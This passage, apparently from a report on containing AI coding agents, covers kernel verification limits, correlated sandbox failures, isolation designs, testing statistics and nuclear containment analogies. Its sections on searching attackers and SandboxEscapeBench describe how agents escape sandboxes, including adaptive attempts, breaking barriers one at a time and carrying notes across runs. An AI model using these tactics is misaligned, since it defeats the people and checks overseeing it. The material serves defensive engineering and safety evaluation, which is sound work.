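| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and they do not change its behaviour |
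| Devices | Those that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly |
| Hardware | It works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Information channels | The hardware model includes all of them, which the developers know is untrue |

The last item affects only confidentiality. The conditions were even stricter when the developers first proved confidentiality for the C code. Slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where they worked, list two restrictions: devices have no direct access to memory and deliver no interrupts (signals that make the processor pause its current task to respond).

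The record since then suggests that the proofs work and that their assumptions matter. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but its release notes support the claim about unverified code. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fix for a possible crash in cache maintenance, one of the areas on the list. The next release followed an audit of unverified code, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

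A proof also depends on its specification being right. *The Proof*, an archived page from seL4's developers at Trustworthy Systems, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Configuration raises the same problem. If an administrator gives two programs write access to each other's memory, seL4 will allow them to use it.

Verified kernels are small because verifying them takes so much work. The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Linux is roughly 4,000 times as long, so verifying it would take about 16 million times the effort if its specification grew in proportion. Splitting a system into modules reduces the effort, and language models that write proofs may reduce it further.

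The coding agent could run in a virtual machine on seL4, which can isolate virtual machines from each other. But seL4's verification covers only a single processor core, and developers have found defects in the unverified versions for several cores and for virtual machines on Intel-type processors. A commercial alternative is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines on some Amazon Web Services computers. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the company verified only a small component that the rest of the hypervisor must go through to access the virtual machines' data. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. The proofs cover starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, but not yet managing some attached devices. They also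 assume that the compiler and the hardware are correct.

### Proving that timing leaks nothing

Timing is the largest gap in seL4's confidentiality proof. The approach behind the verification "has no concept of time" (*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019). This is because the instruction set, the published contract between a processor and the software that runs on it, specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. It deliberately omits timing so that manufacturers can make faster processors without breaking old programs.

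This contract largely leaves out caches, which keep recently used data close to the processor, but any program with a clock can detect them. A spy program can time its own reads to learn which parts of a cache another program has used, much as Mullen's receiver did with pages of memory on Multics.

*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) proposes that operating systems prevent this just as they already stop programs from reading each other's memory. The kernel divides all shared hardware in space or in time. It can split the larger caches outside the processor core by giving each program memory that maps to a different part of the cache. It cannot split the small components inside the core this way, so it resets them whenever it switches between programs. A reset takes longer when there is more to clear, which would itself leak information, so the kernel always waits as long as the slowest possible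 reset.

The prototype closed most of the channels with little overhead, but mainstream Intel-type and Arm processors contained hidden state that no instruction could reset. Other researchers later gave an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction that resets such state. It needed 0.4 per cent more silicon and eliminated every known channel of this kind on that processor. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) tested three commercial processors and found 65.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities in its test suite on all three and 6.8 per cent on none.

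*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) takes up the proof. The contents of a cache depend on the exact order in which a program uses memory, and this order depends on details that manufacturers do not disclose. Buckley and colleagues therefore use a generous estimate of the set of addresses that a program might touch. As long as this set stays within the program's own share of the hardware, the proof covers every possible order. The reasoning resembles havoc, except that it treats the processor, rather than the AI, as unpredictable.

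They showed that no information passes through these timing channels if a model of the kernel keeps each program's addresses within its share and the hardware meets a written list of requirements. They had not yet connected this result to seL4's main proofs, and it applied only to a single core and to programs that are completely isolated from each other. It would not cover the coding agent, which shares a folder with its host. In 2026, Heiser still described the work on timing as in progress.

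### Is containment undecidable?

A well-known argument appears to rule out any such proof for a sufficiently advanced AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) treats a superintelligence as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on it. The paper defines R as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether R will harm humans when given D.

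To show that no such procedure exists, they use the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now take any program T with input I, and build a new program:

HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, and when it has finished, do something that harms humans.

T runs in isolation and hurts nobody, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T stops. Anyone who had the procedure Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. Since no method can answer that question for every T, Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues add that even tiny programs are hard to predict, and mention one with five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

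The reduction is sound, but it assumes that containment requires a control strategy to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, a boundary can be stricter than necessary. The folder rule refuses many harmless writes, such as a note in an unused neighboring folder, so it can be enforced without determining whether a write would do harm.

A boundary also only has to check requests, whereas Harm has to predict what whole programs will do. Suppose HaltHarm runs behind a boundary that does not permit the harmful action. Nobody may be able to tell whether T will ever finish, but if it doesn't, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step, and if it does, HaltHarm requests the action and the boundary blocks it. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues itself relies on this sort of isolation, because it treats running T as harmless on the basis that a Turing machine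 (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is cut off from the outside world.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification but dismissed it because it works only for restricted classes of programs, and a superintelligence would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. Moon and Varshney instead restrict the framework. The AI can be any program, as long as people can verify the much simpler program between it and the world.

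The objection is stronger when it concerns usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues want a superintelligence to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change, and a machine limited to a short list of checkable actions may not help much. Their theorem also applies in full to programs that leave the boundary. The coding agent may write any program inside its folder, and no automatic checker can determine for every such program whether running it elsewhere will do harm. The programmer can still use a checker that rejects some harmless programs, or run the agent's code inside another boundary.

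## Do several barriers make up for the flaws of each?

Proofs cover only some parts of a boundary, so engineers usually put several barriers between an AI system and the things it must not reach. They hope that where one barrier has a flaw, another will hold. This works if an attack has to get past every barrier and the barriers do not tend to fail together.

Barriers that block different routes do not make up for each other's flaws. The coding agent has no network connection and cannot open files outside the shared folder, but neither restriction stops it from hiding data in that folder. A program on the host that copies out only files of permitted types and sizes might serve as a second barrier for that route.

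### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose that each of two barriers fails in one attack out of 1,000, so p = 0.001. If the failures are independent, the failure of one barrier does not make the failure of the other any more likely, and the probability that both fail is

p × p = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million attacks.

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several barriers at once, such as a bug in a kernel that both rely on. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each barrier's failures has causes that defeat all the barriers together. If β is 10 per cent, the calculation has three steps:

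- Shared causes defeat both barriers with probability βp = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.
- Each barrier fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p = 0.0009, and both do so in the same attack with probability 0.0009² = 0.00000081.
- The total is 0.00010081, or about once in 10,000 attacks.

A common-cause share of 10 per cent therefore makes joint failure about 100 times as likely. Shared causes account for nearly all joint failures, so adding a third barrier with the same weakness would barely reduce them. Three independent barriers, by contrast, would fail together only once in a billion attacks. Reducing the common-cause share to 1 per cent would help much more than adding a third barrier with the same weakness, cutting joint failures to about one in 91,000 attacks.

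An agent can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts all fail with probability

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so at least one succeeds with probability of about 63 per cent. With fully independent barriers, the figure would be about 1 per cent.

The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and a real value is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Checking that two barriers fail together only once in a million attacks would take many millions of realistic attacks.

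### Separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several such versions run on the same input and the majority's answer is used. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

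Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, but rounding makes this false in borderline cases. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. A shared classroom did not explain the overlap either, since the common faults they first analysed all involved programs from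 both universities.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. Some supporters of N-version programming objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only the hypothesis that the versions fail independently, and had not claimed that the method never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

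Redundancy still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 131 on average, about a third as many. More than two thirds of the possible trios never failed at all. But if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

Eckhardt and Lee had given a theoretical reason for this, as Ron and colleagues recount. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet still stumble in the same places. The same reasoning applies to barriers. Let d(x) be the probability that a newly built barrier fails against attack x. For two barriers built separately, the probability that both fail, averaged over all attacks, is

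average of d(x)² = (average of d(x))² + variance of d(x)

The variance is zero only if every attack is equally difficult to stop. Otherwise, the barriers fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though they share no parts.

For example, suppose 99 per cent of attacks never work, and each of the rest has a one-in-ten chance of beating any given barrier. Each barrier then fails in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all attacks, as before. Both barriers fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of attacks, which is about what the beta-factor model gives for a common-cause share of 10 per cent.

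### An attacker that searches

These averages assume that attacks arrive at random. An agent looking for a way out can learn which kinds of attack are promising and drop the others. In the last example, an agent that tried only the promising 1 per cent would beat both barriers once in every 100 attempts on average. It would then have a 63 per cent chance of getting past both at least once in 100 attempts, rather than in 10,000.

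The calculation also assumes that each attempt has to beat both barriers at once. If an agent breaks through the first barrier and keeps its access, it can work on the second separately. Even if the barriers are independent, it then needs about 2,000 attempts, 1,000 at each barrier, instead of a million. An operator can make this harder by restoring the virtual machine to a clean copy after every run, but an agent that keeps notes in the shared folder can still build on what it learned from earlier runs.

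An attack that exploits a programming error also usually works until someone fixes the error, unlike a mechanical fault such as a sticking valve, which may come and go. The same attack can therefore open every sandbox that runs the same version of the software, and copies of an agent can share it if they can communicate.

Anthropic reports how much persistence helped attackers against a different kind of defence. The attack was prompt injection, in which text planted in what an AI reads gets it to follow someone else's instructions. In one benchmark, roughly 0.1 per cent of single attempts against the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but attackers who made 100 attempts, adapting to the model's responses, succeeded in 5 to 6 per cent of cases.

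### What different sandboxes share

Four common types of sandbox differ mainly in how much they share with the host computer.

| Type | What the agent's code runs on | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own kernel, with a restricted view of files and programs | The whole kernel and the hardware |
| User-space kernel | An ordinary program that imitates a kernel | The few kernel functions that this program uses, and the hardware |
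| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel, with few virtual devices | The hypervisor, a small program that supplies the devices, and the hardware |
| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel, with a fuller set of virtual devices | The hypervisor, more device software, and the hardware |

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that cover the first three types. It counts how many of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks were within reach, and how many of 28 checks revealed details of the host. It also counts the vulnerabilities disclosed over two years in each product's engine, the part that does the isolating. The last column includes flaws that might allow an escape but have no published complete attack.

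| Engine | Type | Risky features in reach (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Published flaws | Escape-type flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Small virtual machine | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | Small virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

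In the same two years, about 3,500 Linux kernel vulnerabilities became public. In a container, the agent's code uses the host's kernel directly, so any of these flaws that an ordinary program can trigger may let the agent escape. In a virtual machine, a kernel flaw usually gives the agent control only of the guest, the system inside the virtual machine. The agent then needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the device software, to reach the host.

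However, the type of sandbox alone does not determine whether an agent can escape. Firecracker's process is allowed to make only 55 kinds of request to the host's kernel, the fewest the study found, yet both of its published flaws were escape flaws. A small interface limits how much code an agent can attack, but that code may still contain serious bugs. The absence of published flaws in libkrun is also weak evidence that it is secure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public programme of automated testing for it, so it may have undiscovered bugs.

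Some differences came from the products' settings. The container product had disabled the filter that Docker, a widely used container system, normally applies to kernel requests, so its result does not represent containers at their best. The study also left out side channels and actual escape attempts.

Updates varied even more than the engines did. Developers generally released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, and gVisor's fixes often came months before the announcement. But the product built on Cloud Hypervisor had kept the same version for at least 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers released 12 new ones. The default version in the Firecracker product that customers run themselves was 399 days old. The container product, weakest on most other measures, was up to date. A strong type of sandbox with a known, unfixed flaw may therefore be easier to escape than a weaker type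 that is up to date.

Stacking sandboxes on one computer also adds fewer independent barriers than layers. A container inside gVisor has two layers, but both depend on the same host kernel. Firecracker also uses part of the Linux kernel as its hypervisor, so a flaw there could defeat a stack of all three.

A similar problem can arise inside the agent's own software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that run on users' own computers. In all four, the code that controls access to files had the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who took over the text-processing code would therefore have the privileges needed to interfere with the file controls.

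### Enforcement outside the agent's machine

An engineer can reduce this dependence by placing some barriers where they will keep working if others fail. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained root access (full administrative control) in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic kept minimal because it relies on the outer layers for most of the protection.

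The hypervisor's separation of guest from host, for example, does not depend on the guest's cooperation, whereas the rule that the agent runs as an ordinary Linux user is enforced by the guest's own kernel. An agent that exploited a flaw in that kernel would get past all four inner mechanisms at once and have two left to beat. Those four still have some value against an agent that has not found such a flaw.

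Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host, so an agent inside the virtual machine cannot read them, even with root access. But after data left through a permitted destination, Anthropic added a filter inside the virtual machine, where an agent with root access could presumably tamper with it.

In Cowork's first version, the agent's main loop ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside had the authority to grant the agent an exception. Claude Code has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether to confine each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command unconfined. Anthropic later moved Cowork's main loop outside the virtual machine because the whole product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, since code that the agent executes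 still runs inside.

The virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it, so administrators now retrieve logs afterwards. Anthropic concedes that this does not replace live monitoring. Adding a barrier can therefore weaken active monitoring, an effect that simply multiplying failure rates does not account for.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation in response to incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes. The agent runs in one virtual machine. A supervisor program runs in another, where it applies the user's rules, holds the credentials and keeps the logs. Special features of Arm processors isolate the two machines from each other and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has only two external connections, one for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's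 machine.

Before the agent starts, the user lists the network addresses and files that it may use. A request then goes through several steps:

1. The agent's machine passes the request to the supervisor's machine.
2. The supervisor compares it with the list.
3. If the list permits the request, the supervisor carries it out, adding a credential where necessary.
4. The supervisor records the operation.

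This check applies fixed rules, so it is passive. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may control everything in its own machine, including the kernel. Under their assumptions, the agent still cannot change the rules, read the credentials or alter the log. Even if it found another route to the network, it would not have the user's credentials.

The design still has a trusted base, which includes the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine. That software must correctly process whatever the agent sends. A flaw in the firmware could remove the separation on both sides at once. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to eliminate covert channels, and they leave harmful use of services that the user has permitted out of scope.

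Their prototype ran on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. Network throughput fell by 51 to 70 per cent, but they expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. File performance fell by less than 15 per cent.

### Making barriers different in fact

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for failures that redundant parts share and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. Someone confining an AI system can do the same by asking what single fault, person or event would defeat two barriers at once.

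Efforts to keep barriers from failing together should start with the code they share, including the kernel and libraries underneath each one. Code that looks different may still share flaws. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that research on AI-written programs has measured their variety and correctness, neither of which shows whether they fail on the same inputs. Each barrier's rules also need a separate author, because two filters with the same mistaken allowlist will let through the same harmful traffic.

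But writing a new barrier just to make it different from the others is risky. In Anthropic's products, the hypervisors, gVisor and the standard filters on kernel requests proved dependable, while a network filter the company had built itself failed. Two established products from different developers are probably better than one established product and one improvised one.

Separate hardware protects against faults in a processor and removes many of the covert channels that sharing creates. Separate update paths prevent one faulty or malicious update from reaching both barriers, although someone then has to keep both up to date. Separate administrators ensure that no one person can switch off both barriers by mistake or after being deceived. This separation is worth little if one password or key opens both control panels, because whoever obtains it has to defeat only one barrier.

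For the coding agent, the programmer's company could connect the host to its network only through a firewall on a separate device. The firewall would come from a different manufacturer and drop all traffic from the host. Another team would manage it with its own accounts. The agent would have to defeat both the hypervisor and the firewall to send data over the network. The firewall would not make the shared folder any safer. If an update gave the virtual machine a network adapter by mistake, the firewall would keep dropping the traffic, so people might not notice that only one barrier was left.

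## What can testing show, and how often must a boundary be inspected?

The calculations for several barriers assumed a known failure rate for each one, such as one attack in 1,000. A tester can estimate that rate by attacking a barrier many times and counting how often it fails. But a well-built barrier may never fail during the test, and the tester then has to work out what can be concluded from zero failures.

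### The rule of three

Suppose that a barrier fails in each trial with the same probability p, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it survives n trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If p is high, a long clean record is unlikely. By the usual convention, the tester rejects every value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to

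p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. The paper restricts the formula to n above 30.

Running 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial is an eight-hour run of the coding agent, that is about 24 million hours of running time.

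| Claimed failure rate per run | Clean runs needed | Time on one computer | Time on 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 days | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2,700 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 2.7 million years | 2,700 years |

Passing all 3,000 trials gives an upper bound on the boundary's failure rate, not an estimate of it. A flawless boundary would pass every trial, but a boundary that fails on average once in 5,000 trials would also do so more often than not.

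To be cautious, people sometimes use the bound as the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire when the number is used in a later decision, and recommends using all the available information. Suppose a company has tested an established hypervisor 3,000 times and an improvised network filter 30,000 times, because the filter is quicker to test, and neither has failed. The filter's bound is ten times lower, but the hypervisor's long record with other users may still make it the safer choice.

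### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers encountered these numbers decades ago. A common requirement for critical airliner systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such a strict limit makes sense because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this limit runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers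 could rarely afford more than ten.

Repairing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Engineers can use the intervals between failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair, which is called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program from an earlier experiment. According to the model, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

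Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how likely software is to survive another t hours if it has already run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A boundary that has held through 1,000 hours of testing therefore has a 99.2 per cent chance of holding for one more eight-hour run. It has a 50 per cent chance of holding for another 1,000 hours and a 9 per cent chance of holding for another 10,000.

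Claiming much more requires evidence from outside the test, and Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the possible sources. A good track record adds only limited confidence. If a team has built n systems and all of them met their targets, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one will meet its targets at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that observer should still expect a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Simple designs, small changes to trusted designs, and proofs also help. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence raises confidence, but not enough to validate the most demanding requirements.

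*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject and judged that the basic message of the earlier work still held. It also rejected some readers' belief that the earlier work had set a single numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment itself was correct.

Some parts of a boundary are suited to long tests. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that rarely receive input in use but can be tested quickly. If such a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would take 16 days. The path check for an agent that may write in only one folder is similarly quick to test. A computer that tried 10,000 paths a second would test three billion in three and a half days, enough to support a failure rate of one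 in a billion for paths chosen in the same way. But the result would be worthless if the test program and the check contained the same error about which folders count as inside.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini also distinguished evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. Testing mostly provides the first kind, while proof and careful development provide the second. The difference matters for a boundary that has to last. If an engineer has good grounds to be 99 per cent sure that the path check contains no fault, the chance that it never fails is at least 99 per cent, however many requests it handles. A clean test record gives no such guarantee, because the chance of at least one failure grows with use.

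### Testing against a capable AI

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. A capable AI can violate both requirements.

Even for ordinary software, test inputs must resemble those the software will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that a test in one environment could not predict reliability in another. The coding agent might complete 3,000 runs on tidy sample projects and then receive a real project with unusual build software or complicated links between folders. An agent that changes its surroundings can also move further from the tested conditions as it works.

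Random tests also provide little evidence of how a boundary will hold against an agent that searches for faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters in normal use, but an agent that can read the software might find and trigger it within hours. Suppose the path check goes wrong for one path in a billion. A test with three million random paths would miss the error 99.7 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that understood the code could write that path on its first attempt.

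Testers therefore need a skilled attacker who tries to get out, which is one reason OpenAI is investing in models that attack its own boundaries. In such a test, n is the number of attempts by one attacker with a certain budget. The attempts are not independent either, because copies of the same model tend to try the same approaches. If 3,000 runs cover only 30 different approaches, the bound is closer to one in ten than to one in 1,000.

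In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released SandboxEscapeBench, which places AI agents in sandboxes that deliberately contain known weaknesses. The two best models in the first round escaped in about half of their runs. The benchmark measures how well models find and use a weakness that is already there. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) caution that the results do not show how often defended sandboxes fail in practice.

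Benchmark runs without an escape are also hard to interpret. Success rates rose steadily as models received larger token budgets, so Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of escapes at one budget does not rule out a weakness. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap. Some models also stopped before their budgets ran out. GPT-5.2 did so in 92 per cent of its failed runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 may therefore have failed to escape some sandboxes only because it stopped early.

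Models found four ways out that Marchand and colleagues had not intended and had to close, so the testers' own list of weaknesses was incomplete. Each model also had only five attempts at each task, and five attempts without an escape are weak evidence that the boundary holds. The model's true escape rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound given by the exact form of the rule of three.

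No model in the first round completed any task in the two hardest grades. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview completed every task at least once in five attempts, and the test sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of its failed runs. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in 30 to 32 runs. Marchand and colleagues gave the newer models up to 40 times as many tokens, so greater skill may not account for the whole improvement. But an operator who had concluded from the first round that the hardest weaknesses were out of reach would have been wrong within months.

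A clean record therefore no longer counts when a stronger model arrives, and n goes back to zero. It also loses much of its value when engineers change the boundary. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seemed to be another long run without failures.

### Choosing the isolation before a test

A tester also has to contain the agent during the test, before knowing how skilled it is. SandboxEscapeBench therefore puts each sandbox inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the sandbox is still confined.

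UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025, offers a set of sandboxes for tests in general and a protocol for choosing between them. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes.

| Axis | What it restricts | The coding agent's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code | May run any code |
| Host | Whether the model can escape into the computer that runs the sandbox, or damage it | Virtual machine with one shared folder |
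| Network | Which outside systems the model can contact | No connection |

Separate axes are useful because tests require different kinds of access. A test of hacking skill may require code execution and a few practice targets but no internet access, whereas a test of online research may need the internet but no ability to run code. A single "high" or "low" isolation level would restrict one of these tests too much or the other too little.

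At UK AISI, a senior person responsible for the test and a technical lead turn the three ratings into a decision case by case, without a formula. More capable models and riskier tests need stronger sandboxes. The toolkit includes containers for getting started, a system that manages larger groups of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. The program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day attack this program, but its main concern in 2025 was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident.

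### Barriers that fail silently

A boundary that passes its test may fail the following week without anyone noticing. This happened at a nuclear power plant in Michigan.

The containment is the building or vessel around a reactor that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Pipes that pass through its wall have valves to seal them. In September 1979, staff at the Palisades plant were preparing to test two of these valves when they found both locked open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Information Notice No. 79-26, Breach of Containment Integrity* (1979), the valves may have been open since April 1978, and the plant had operated for most of that time. No accident occurred, but if a serious one had, radioactive material could have escaped through the valves.

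The staff's containment checklist, which they went through before each start from a cold shutdown, did not include these valves. The mistake probably came from a test in April 1978, when staff checked the filters on the same pipe. The instructions did not say clearly enough how to leave the valves afterwards, so one poor procedure defeated two barriers in a row.

Reliability engineers have a simple estimate of how much of the time such a barrier is out of action. Suppose it fails at a rate of λ per day, and an inspection every T days finds and repairs any failure. During one interval, the barrier fails with probability of about λT. A failure can happen at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it, or T/2 days, before the inspection. The average share of time for which the barrier is open is then

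λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2

For a boundary that someone misconfigures once in 500 days on average, λ is 1/500.

| Time between inspections | Average time until discovery | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.1 per cent |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.7 per cent |
| 30 days | 15 days | 3 per cent |
| 90 days | 45 days | 9 per cent |

The estimate works only if T is much shorter than the average time between failures and the inspection finds every failure. Suppose that daily inspections miss one kind of misconfiguration in ten, as the Palisades checklist omitted two valves. Suppose also that the missed kind occurs once in 5,000 days and stays until someone happens to discover it. Over the first year, the boundary would be open nearly 4 per cent of the time, instead of 0.1 per cent. Extending the checklist would help far more than going through the old one every hour.

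Inspections can also cause failures. If each one has a probability q of leaving the barrier open until the next, the share of time open rises to about λT/2 + q. With q at one in 1,000, daily inspection gives a share of 0.2 per cent, and inspecting more often cannot bring it below 0.1 per cent. An automatic inspection that does not alter the barrier avoids most of this problem.

### Leak tests on reactor containments

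American law requires leak testing as a condition of every operating licence for a water-cooled power reactor. *Appendix J to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations describes three kinds of test. In a Type A test, staff raise the air pressure inside the containment and measure how much air escapes from the whole structure. Type B tests check seals, hatches and other openings for leaks, and Type C tests check the valves on pipes.

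The law allows some leakage from a reactor's containment. Kauffman (2002), in *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J*, gives typical limits of 0.1 or 1 per cent of the contained air a day, depending on the type of reactor. A plant can therefore pass or fail on its measured leak rate, and the operator of an AI system might similarly set a maximum rate for a covert channel.

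The Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to test the containment before the reactor first operates, at intervals afterwards, and after certain events. Plants must test the affected area after a major modification, and an air lock within three days if someone opens it while the containment needs to be tight. Before a test, staff must close the valves in the normal way, without tightening them by hand. Otherwise the test would measure how well the containment works after careful preparation, which staff would have no time for in an accident.

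Kauffman cites a 1988 study in which local tests accounted for 99 per cent of the leaks that plants detected. A full set of local tests cost about $165,000, compared with $1.89 million for one test of the whole containment. But a whole-containment test covers openings that nobody thought to list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Containment Failure* describes such a case at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A test during start-up showed gas leaking at ten times the permitted rate, and a day later workers traced the leak to a hatch with three loose bolts.

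Since 1995, plants with good records have been able to go as long as ten years between whole-containment tests, up from about three. A later guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, allows fifteen. Kauffman acknowledged that plants would probably discover a deteriorating containment later than before. He still considered the change safe because small leaks add little to the overall risk, which comes mainly from accidents that break or bypass the containment.

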